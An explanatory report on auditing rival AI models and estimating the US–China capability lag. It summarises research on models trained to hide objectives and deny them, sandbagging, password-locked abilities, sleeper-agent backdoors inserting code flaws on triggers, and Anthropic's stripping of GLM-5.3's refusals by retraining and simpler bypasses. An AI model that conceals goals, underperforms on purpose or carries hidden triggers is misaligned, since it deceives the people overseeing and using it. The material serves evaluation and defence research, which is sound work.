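Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that every auditor should have at least black-box access. In their view, an auditor can attribute an output to the system that produced it, whereas evidence from training data or source code may not show how the finished system behaves. They also argue that the same black-box test works on systems with different designs, costs less than a deeper examination, and does not expose the developer's trade secrets.

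Some of these advantages matter more than others to someone assessing a rival. Comparing a Chinese model with an American one requires a test that works on both, and probes built for one model don't transfer directly to another. Low cost also matters to an institute that has to test several models a month. Protecting trade secrets is irrelevant once a developer has published the weights. A rival's interface doesn't guarantee which model answered, so an assessor may not be able to attribute an output with confidence.

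Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and they suggest adding information such as token probabilities where needed. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how far audits should go beyond outputs by default. Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to find rare or concealed failures, while Cen and Alur give more weight to tests that many auditors can afford and repeat.

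One proposal is to treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, states what evidence would overturn it, and sets in advance how often the test may overturn it wrongly. If the auditor suspects sandbagging, the presumption might be that the model did its best. A low score on a hard test would not overturn it, since a weak model would get the same score. The auditor would need evidence that a weak model is unlikely to produce, and retraining is one possible source.

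### Searches for a hidden objective

The best-known experiment on access comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic. They trained a model to give answers that it believed automated graders would score highly, even where the graders rewarded the wrong things. The model did not admit to this when asked. Four teams that did not know the objective had about three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

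The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break the model's internal activity into separate features that a person can try to name.

This result favours deeper access, but not necessarily access to the weights. No team had the weights without the training data, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. An assessor who downloads Kimi K3 gets the weights and a technical report, but not Moonshot AI's training data. The sample is also very small, with only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the chance of it being the interface team would still be one in four.

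Sheshadri, Ewart, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to write varied prompts. Tools for reading the models' internals sometimes helped, but less.

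Marks and colleagues relied on human researchers, several of whom specialised in model internals, whereas *AuditBench* used an agent. Some tools in *AuditBench* produced useful evidence when examined on their own but did not improve the agent's results. The agent may have failed to interpret the evidence or to decide what to test next, so the internals could contain more information than it could use. Success also depended on how the *AuditBench* models were made, so the ranking of tools may not hold for a secret that arose by accident.

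In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd, Wang and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of information but deny having it. A black-box technique worked best in at least two of the three cases. It required control over the text that the model continues, which some providers don't allow. An assessor with the weights always has this control, so hosting a model can improve even black-box tests.

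### Recovering an ability that a model hides

Sandbagging threatens a capability estimate more directly than a hidden objective does, because it lowers the score itself. A model might sandbag because it was trained to, or because it detects that it is being tested and has an incentive to score badly. A developer could also design a public model to look weaker than it is, though there is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has done this.

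Three experiments tested how well assessors can recover a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used models that performed well only if the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to restore the full ability without the password.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij, Teoh et al., 2025) used similar models, along with a new kind that was harder to unlock. It compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. UK AISI and its partners ran the third experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black, Bowen et al., 2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another tried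 to identify these sandbaggers.

| Experiment | Prompting and outputs | Internal activity | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Without the password, the models looked weak | Not part of the main comparison | A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the full ability |
| Hofstätter and colleagues | Recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but not on programming in the harder models | Steering failed on the multiple-choice questions and on programming in the harder models | The only method that recovered programming ability in the harder models |
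| Taylor and colleagues | Could not reliably separate sandbaggers from models that were really weak | More promising, but not reliable | One correct demonstration restored full performance, but training also improved some honest models |

Retraining recovered ability more effectively than any other method in all three experiments, but it was less useful for identifying which models had been sandbagging. UK AISI's researchers therefore recommended that developers train a model on examples of the task before measuring it, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This gives a better estimate of what the model can do even if nobody finds out why the first score was low.

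The method depends on having good demonstrations. A tester can write correct solutions to school mathematics problems, but there may be nobody who can demonstrate a skill that exceeds the best human experts' abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which uses scores of the model's own attempts instead of demonstrations. This often worked, but it needs some successes to reward. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, a tester has a 63% chance of seeing at least one success in 1,000 attempts. If it succeeds once in a million, that chance is about 0.1%.

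All of these models hid their abilities because researchers had trained them to. A model that had developed the same behaviour on its own might respond differently to retraining, and a more capable model might resist it. The experiments also used much smaller models than K3. They show that retraining can recover hidden ability, but their success rates may not apply to a leading model in 2026.

Another test uses the weights but needs no demonstrations. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2024) added small random changes to models' weights. This usually lowers a model's score, but it raised the scores of some models that were sandbagging. A rise would be a reason to investigate further, but a fall would not rule out sandbagging, because the changes might damage the ability before they disrupted whatever was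 hiding it.

### Skill uncovered or skill taught

If a model scores higher after retraining, the training may have uncovered a skill the model already had, or it may have taught the model something new. Perplexity, an American search company, produced an ambiguous case in February 2025 when it used about 40,000 prompts to retrain DeepSeek R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. The new version, R1 1776, answered many questions that the original had avoided. R1 had almost certainly learned about some of these subjects from its original training data, but Perplexity's examples may have supplied other facts.

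One control is to train the model on very few examples. A single solved problem cannot teach a model chemistry, so a large improvement after one example probably comes from knowledge the model already had. But one example can also show the model how to format its answers. If an automatic grader had been rejecting correct answers because of their format, the score would rise even if the model had not been sandbagging. The tester can check for this by training another copy of the model on answers with the right format but unrelated content.

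A reference model provides a further control. The tester gives the same training to a model of similar ability that is not under suspicion, then compares the two improvements:

D = (A₁ − A₀) − (R₁ − R₀).

Here A₀ and A₁ are the suspected model's scores before and after training, and R₀ and R₁ are the reference model's. If the suspected model rises from 30% to 62% and the reference model from 31% to 40%, D is 32 − 9 = 23 percentage points. The reference model's gain suggests that about 9 points of the suspected model's gain came from ordinary learning or better formatting. The other 23 could come from hidden skill, but the suspected model may simply learn faster. Training several reference models would give a better idea of how much gains normally vary.

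Without this comparison, the tester can mistake an honest model for a sandbagger. This problem arose in the UK AISI experiment, where training also raised some honest models' scores.

The tester can also train the model on one skill and measure another. Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking one ability sometimes unlocked others, even when different passwords locked them. Training on one kind of task is unlikely to teach the model an unrelated one, so improvement on the second task suggests that the skill was already present but hidden.

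Casademunt, Cywiński, Tran and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to real Chinese models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, but sometimes answered correctly. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty made the answers more truthful. Because the examples were not about the censored subjects, the training probably uncovered knowledge the models already had. Putting sample questions and answers in the prompt was also among the most reliable methods, so an assessor could have found much of this knowledge without retraining. No method eliminated the false answers.

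Moonshot AI said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber ability, but prompting might give the same low score whether the skill was suppressed or largely removed. A tester with the weights could try to restore the skill by retraining the model. If a few examples were enough, Moonshot had probably only suppressed it. If it took thousands of examples and a long training run, the tester would have more reason to think that much of the skill was gone.

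Retraining could also help explain a poor result on a long task. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that UK AISI's simulated network attacks cannot show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep to a plan. A tester with the weights could train the model on long tasks unrelated to hacking and run the attack again. A large improvement would suggest that poor planning had contributed to the failure, provided a reference model did not improve as much.

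How much the distinction matters depends on the assessor's purpose. An assessor preparing for an attacker who can retrain the model needs to know what it could do afterwards, whether the ability was already there or came from the retraining. But if the purpose is to compare Moonshot's progress with OpenAI's, the assessor should not credit Moonshot with a skill that the assessor taught the model.

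### Estimating a ceiling

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang et al., 2025) describes a study OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. The researchers tried to estimate the most harm that others could do with the model. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a large computing budget, and retrained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared the retrained model with other open-weight and closed models.

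The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI stood to benefit from the release, but it also knew the model well and had the tools used to train it. An outside team would probably have started at a disadvantage.

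A study like this gives the best result from the methods the team tried, so it can't prove that a ceiling is final. Another team might get a better result, and later attackers may have better training data and scaffolds. OpenAI's comparison used models available in August 2025, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss would perform if retrained with 2026 methods.

A foreign assessor would need considerable hardware to do the same with K3 through full retraining. A common method uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weight, its gradient and the information used to update it. For 2.8 trillion weights, that is about 44.8 terabytes, or the memory of roughly 156 B300 processors, compared with the eight processors needed to run the model.

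Most testers use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen, Wallis and colleagues' *LoRA* (2021). It leaves each large matrix of weights W unchanged and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA.

A matrix with 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, matching K3's width, has about 51.4 million weights. If the low-rank matrices B and A have 16 columns and 16 rows respectively, together they have only 229,376 weights, or about 0.45% as many. The tester still has to load the whole model, but needs far less extra memory for training. However, such a small change may not achieve everything that full retraining could. Low-rank adaptation is a sensible way to look for a suppressed skill, but a poor result would not establish the limit of what the model can do.

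### The cost of removing safeguards

Removing a model's refusals takes much less work than making it as capable as possible. In its November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee claimed that GLM-5.3's safeguards "can be stripped away for a few thousand dollars in compute". The sentence gives no source, but it comes shortly after a reference to an American developer's September findings about the same model, which suggests that the source is Anthropic's study by Fasano and colleagues.

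That study is probably the source of the figure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Anthropic needed 2,200 GPU-hours to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3-Flash, at an estimated cost of $4,400. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI processor, so the estimate assumes a price of $2 per hour. The article also quotes a rental price of $3.79 an hour for an H200. At that rate, the work would cost about $8,340.

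GLM-5.3-Flash is a smaller version of GLM-5.3, so the figure may be too low for the full model the committee was discussing. The figure also leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Tom's Hardware estimates that generating 100 million tokens on eight rented processors would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. This assumes a total speed of 100 tokens per second, so a user who ran several requests at once would probably pay less per token.

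Anthropic's results show that testing only the published version can be very misleading. As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models. After the change, it refused only 6% of them, and the Flash version refused 14%.

A model that refuses less after retraining isn't necessarily more capable, because retraining can damage its other skills. Anthropic found that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari.

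Tom's Hardware reports that two methods simpler than retraining got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% and 92% of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if people see open weights as dangerous. But the weights are public, so anyone with the necessary hardware can repeat the tests. The committee's claim is broadly right about the cost of removing refusals, but it doesn't show that a few thousand dollars is enough to produce a working attack.

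### False alarms and hidden triggers

Examining a model's internals is most useful when the assessor has some idea of what to look for. Otherwise, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and a probe detects 90% of sandbaggers but wrongly flags 5% of honest models. It will flag about 9 sandbaggers and 50 honest models, so only about 15% of its warnings will be correct. Cen and Alur's approach requires the auditor to choose the acceptable error rate in advance. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more sandbaggers.

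The same problem arises within a single model. An assessor might search 10,000 internal features for signs of deception. If each harmless feature had a 1% chance of looking suspicious, the search would produce about 100 false leads. A probe can also respond to the wrong thing. If the deceptive examples used to train it were all about politics, it might detect political subjects rather than deception.

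Hidden triggers, which are words or conditions that make a model behave differently, are harder to rule out because an ordinary test may never include them. K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, so there are about 4 quadrillion possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 130 years. A trigger can also be a subject or a date, which can be worded in many ways.

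Outputs alone are sometimes enough to reveal a trigger that changes a model's behavior. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned certain politically sensitive subjects. About 19% of its programs had security flaws when requests mentioned none of these subjects, compared with 27% when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tested the downloaded model, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not have caused the difference. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned the difference, which may have been a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese government positions.

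CrowdStrike found this pattern because it guessed which subjects to test. Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) studied a less obvious kind of trigger in *Sleeper Agents*. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024, so a tester who never changed the year would have missed the difference. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

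In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell, Schiefer and colleagues at Anthropic later showed that probes of such models' internals could predict when a model was about to misbehave. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, a good probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to measure this. A probe can detect impending bad behaviour while the model is running, but it doesn't identify which prompt will cause it. The researchers also cautioned that the signal might be unusually clear because the behaviour had been deliberately planted.

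Some newer methods search for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* by Bullwinkel, Severi, Hines and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft, describes a scanner that does this. The scanner needs the model's files, so an assessor could run it on a copy of K3 but not on Claude. Microsoft warned that it works best on triggers that produce a fixed response, so subtler changes in behaviour are harder to detect.

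Theoretical results also give reason to doubt that any scan could provide complete assurance. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues proved that a developer could hide a trigger that no efficient black-box test would find, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. For some simple kinds of model, they proved that the trigger would remain undetectable even to someone with the weights and training data. This second proof doesn't cover today's large language models, but it shows that having the weights doesn't guarantee that an assessor can find every trigger.

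### The shortage of specialists

Few people can interpret internal evidence, even when it is useful. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that researchers needed a few hours to understand the calculations behind a prompt of only tens of words. Their method captured only part of the model's computation. A cyber test can produce millions of tokens, so specialists could examine only a small part of that output this closely.

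Examining a model's internals also requires tools built for that model. In April 2025, the American company Goodfire published sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which let outside researchers study some of the features inside a leading Chinese model. Researchers cannot simply reuse those tools on K3, because its internal activity is organised differently. They have to train new ones and check what the features represent.

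AI agents may eventually do much of this work. The agent in *AuditBench* could already investigate dozens of models, but tools that gave good evidence on their own often didn't help it. For now, an assessor with few specialists would probably learn more about a rival model's abilities by retraining it on well-chosen examples than by trying to interpret its internals. Examining the internals is easier to justify when a test has found a specific anomaly for the specialists to explain, such as R1 writing less secure code when the prompt mentions Tibet.

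## Turning test scores into an estimate of the gap

Most published comparisons of American and Chinese models use test scores, without retraining the models or inspecting their internals. These scores do not directly show how far behind a rival is, because a difference of seven percentage points can be large on one test and small on another. Governments usually want the gap expressed in months. This measure, called capability lag, is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival's model that performs equally well. CAISI has explained in some detail how it calculates this lag for Chinese models.

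### From scores to abilities

CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, from the record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, CAISI (2026) gives the probability that model i solves task j as

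pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match the recorded results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

The formula implies that a model's odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). The ratio of two models' odds is the same on every task, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and V4 Pro scores 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's.

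If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds of success are 4 to 1. V4's odds are then 4 ÷ 14, or about 0.29 to 1, which is a success rate of 22%. The table repeats the calculation for an easier and a harder task.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 88% |
| Medium | 80% | 22% |
| Hard | 20% | 2% |
| Average of the three | 66% | 37% |

Average scores understate differences in ability when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times V4's on each task, but only 3.3 times V4's when calculated from the averages. This is one reason V4 can look fairly close to GPT-5.5 on many individual benchmarks and still be 460 points behind.

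CAISI gives both abilities a 95% margin of ±28 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference is 460 ± 40 points, and the ratio of the odds is between about 11 and 18. These margins assume that the formula, which gives each model a single ability, is right. But V4 matches GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition and is far behind it on abstract puzzles. A user who needed only mathematics would find a gap much smaller than 460 points.

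### From points to months

CAISI next plots each country's frontier models by release date. It counts a model as frontier if its estimated ability is higher than that of every earlier model from the same country. It then fits a straight line through those models. If the American line is θ = a + bt, and a Chinese model with ability θ_R comes out at time t_R, the lag is

L = t_R − (θ_R − a) / b.

The second term is the date at which the American line reached the Chinese model's level. CAISI found that V4, from April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. As a simple illustration, if GPT-5's ability was also 800, a straight line from there to GPT-5.5's 1260 in April rises 57.5 points a month, and V4's lag is eight months. An error of 28 points in the estimate of V4's ability would change the lag by only about half a month.

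The choice of a straight line may matter more. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scores 999. If GPT-5 scored 800, the American frontier rose about 33 points a month from August to February, then 261 points in roughly two months. A straight line smooths out this jump, so it can give a different date than finding the American model with the nearest score.

The lag also measures only how long ago American models passed the Chinese model's level, not how long Chinese developers will need to reach the current American level. Catching up may be harder if the latest advance was unusually large. The lag depends on release dates too, so a developer that holds back a finished model for safety tests will look further behind than it is.

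### DeepSeek V4: two months behind or eight

DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI summarises them, put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's scale, V4 is 199 points below Opus 4.6, which means its odds of solving a task are about a third of Opus 4.6's. CAISI's estimate of the lag is also about six months longer than DeepSeek's results imply.

CAISI's results show where the difference lies.

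| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
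| PortBench (rewriting software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

SWE-bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering, but V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the first and 34 on the second. The difference is not just an effect of using percentages. GPT-5.5's odds are about 1.5 times V4's on SWE-bench Verified and 4.5 times on PortBench. (The second figure is only a rough guide, because PortBench gives partial credit for each program.)

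The simplest explanation is that V4 had seen the public tasks, or many like them, in training. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from well-known GitHub projects whose fixes are also public, so a developer who trains on large amounts of code may include the answers by accident. American developers also train on public code, so this explanation holds only if V4 gained more from it than GPT-5.5 did.

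The hacking puzzles don't fit this explanation well. They are public, yet V4 trails GPT-5.5 on them by 39 points, the widest gap in the table. CAISI tested V4 on only some of these puzzles and used item response theory to estimate its full score, so that 32% figure is less certain than most of the others. Still, publication alone didn't give V4 a good score. V4 may be weaker at long tasks that involve building something unfamiliar.

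An assessor could test these explanations by writing new repair problems in the style of SWE-bench, using bugs that programmers found after V4's training ended. If V4's score fell sharply on the new problems and GPT-5.5's did not, V4 had probably seen the old ones in training. If V4 still scored about 74%, it is more likely that V4 is good at repairs and bad at rewriting whole programs.

DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks probably also contributed. Developers tend to report the tests they used to guide their work, and can leave out poor results. This selection raises the average reported score even without training on the tests. If a model's results scatter around its true level in a bell curve, the better half will average 0.8 standard deviations above that level.

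CAISI committed to its suite of benchmarks before seeing the results, which protects against this problem. But its figure comparing the two accounts places DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside only those from CAISI's suite on which V4 lags, so the contrast looks sharper than it would with the whole suite. The eight-month estimate uses the whole suite, including the mathematics tests on which V4 did well.

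CAISI made other choices that affect the estimated lag. It gave equal weight to five domains, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the table, counts for as much as all the mathematics tests together. CAISI also used the same simple scaffold for every model's agent tasks, and V4 might have done better with software designed for it.

The same disagreement arose over GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as rivalling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent. But CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. It scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60%.

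### Distillation as an explanation

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on an American model's answers, could also produce good scores on familiar tests and worse scores on others. The new model will improve most on the kinds of question the developer asked. If those questions resembled public benchmarks, the new model would do well on the benchmarks without acquiring all of the American model's ability.

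If this explanation is right, a model should be especially weak on tasks that American models refuse. The Decoder used it to account for Kimi K3's poor results on exploits, and it would also fit V4's low score on hacking puzzles. But refusals cannot explain V4's results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, because American models don't normally refuse to translate a program into another language or solve an abstract puzzle.

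Distillation is only one way Chinese developers can benefit from American work. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American firms are helping supply the data that trains Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the term "drafting" instead, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. The term includes copying methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, buying the same training environments more cheaply, reading published research, and espionage.

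ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work in these ways. By that estimate, drafting as a whole reduces the lag by about seven months. This figure is much less certain than a measured lag because nobody has observed Chinese developers working without American models to follow. It also concerns how China would fare without those models, not what V4 can do now.

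### CAISI's series of evaluations

CAISI and NIST have published results for a succession of Chinese models. The lags for GLM-5.2 in the table come from subtracting release dates.

| Model and date of publication | CAISI's finding | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 | None in NIST's summary |
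| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | The best Chinese model at its release, but below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on software and cyber agent tasks | None given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in cyber | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Above GLM-5.2 in cyber, from a limited set of tests | None given |
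| GLM-5.3, September 2026 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model | About 4 months in cyber |

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, but the size of the improvement varied by test. The two models tied at 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and were 1.4 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. K2 Thinking made a fairly large gain on CVE-Bench, another cyber test, where it scored 50.5% against 36.7% for V3.1.

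The four-month lag in September covers only cyber, where CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 already implied a lag of four months in July. On that evidence, the cyber lag did not change between the two GLM models, so the lags of eight, six and four months do not show that China halved the overall gap between May and September.

The fall from eight months to six in the overall estimate is also uncertain. In July CAISI reported very similar scores for GLM-5.2 and V4:

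- 75.3% and 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified;
- 74.5% and 73.5% on FrontierScience;
- 91.4% and 90.4% on GPQA Diamond;
- 41.7% and 43.8% on PortBench.

All of these differences are within the margins of error. GLM-5.2 did better on the hacking puzzles, with 39% against V4's estimated 32%.

CAISI nevertheless matched GLM-5.2 with an American model four months newer than the one it matched with V4. Changes to the tests may explain part of that difference. The May evaluation gave a fifth of the weight to abstract reasoning, where V4 did badly, while the July assessment describes no abstract reasoning test and adds ExploitBench. To know how much Chinese models had improved, CAISI would have to score both models on the same tests.

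### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

In September 2026 two American organisations published assessments of GLM-5.3's ability to attack software. CAISI published first, on 17 September. NIST estimated that the model was about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

The claim that GLM-5.3 had approached Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic, which made Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. They also cited CAISI's assessment, so readers could easily attribute both conclusions to the US government.

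Anthropic's main evidence was its ExploitBench comparison, in which GLM-5.3 produced 50 full exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56 in the same number. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a 3-percentage-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview. The true interval is wider because the attempts covered only 41 flaws. The result is good evidence that the two models were close on this test, but not that they were equal.

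Anthropic also used a private test of attacks on compiled programs. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. This is weak evidence by itself, because if GLM-5.3 and Opus 4.6 were equally able, all four successes would go to GLM-5.3 by chance about 6% of the time.

Other testers' results support a large improvement over GLM-5.2. Z.ai claims in its model card that GLM-5.3 more than doubles its predecessor's scores on exploitation benchmarks. Japan's AI Safety Institute reached a similar result in an evaluation of 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai reported 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, though Z.ai and CAISI may have run and scored the test differently.

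Z.ai itself compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, and its results show a wider gap. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, and it completed 247 tasks to GLM-5.3's 130 in ExploitGym, a six-hour test, according to eWeek. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher, 84.5% to 83.8%, on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws rather than exploiting them. So "close to Mythos" fairly describes GLM-5.3's exploit writing only if "Mythos" means the model Anthropic announced in April.

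GLM-5.3 was much further behind in long attacks. The security company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The scenarios were not identical, but the differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

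Outside evidence also shows progress in programming. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 fifth, on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software projects. GLM-5.3 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. The ranking shows the order of the models but not how many months separate them.

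GLM-5.3 also bears on the distillation argument, because its Chinese developer, Z.ai, says it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from later training. If so, later training more than doubled the model's exploit scores in about two months, in a field where public American models refuse much of the work. That suggests the earlier weakness was not a lasting result of depending on American models' answers. But American agencies have accused Chinese developers of getting past those refusals, so the later training could still have included distillation.

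### Why published estimates differ

UK AISI reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases, rather than fitting a trend line.

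On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute gave the network result less weight because it had fewer tests of that kind. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, so the two institutes agree on this model when they measure similar skills.

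Much of the apparent conflict with CAISI's eight-month estimate comes from comparing different models and subjects. That estimate covers V4's performance across five domains. In UK AISI's cyber tests, V4 was five months behind on short tasks and more than seven months behind on The Last Ones. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the frontier even when Anthropic released it.

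The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated a lag of about four months for open-weight models. Tom's Hardware attributes to Epoch AI an estimate of six to seven months for Chinese models. Both estimates can be right because they concern different groups. An American or European developer may at times have the best open-weight model, which shortens the lag for open models but not for Chinese ones. Averages over different periods could also produce different figures.

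| Estimate | What it compares | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with the American frontier | Five domains | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with similar closed models | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST, September 2026, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 with leading American systems | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with leading models | General ability | About 4 months |
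| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese with American models | General ability | 6 to 7 months |

Even within cyber, the choice of test can change how models rank. In CAISI's July results, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview 70.5% to 65.6% on hacking puzzles, but Mythos Preview led 57.2% to 40.7% on ExploitBench. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* argues that many of the tests first used to compare these two models were so easy for both that they hid Mythos Preview's advantage in writing exploits. Tests that are too easy will also make a Chinese model look closer to the frontier than it is.

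In May, The Decoder contrasted CAISI's widening gap with a steadier one from Artificial Analysis's combined index. A gap measured in points can widen even when the lag in months stays the same. If Chinese models always trail by eight months and American models gain 30 points a month, the gap is 240 points. If American models start gaining 57.5 points a month, the same lag eventually produces a gap of 460 points. The two organisations also use different tests and scales, so neither gap can be converted directly into the other.

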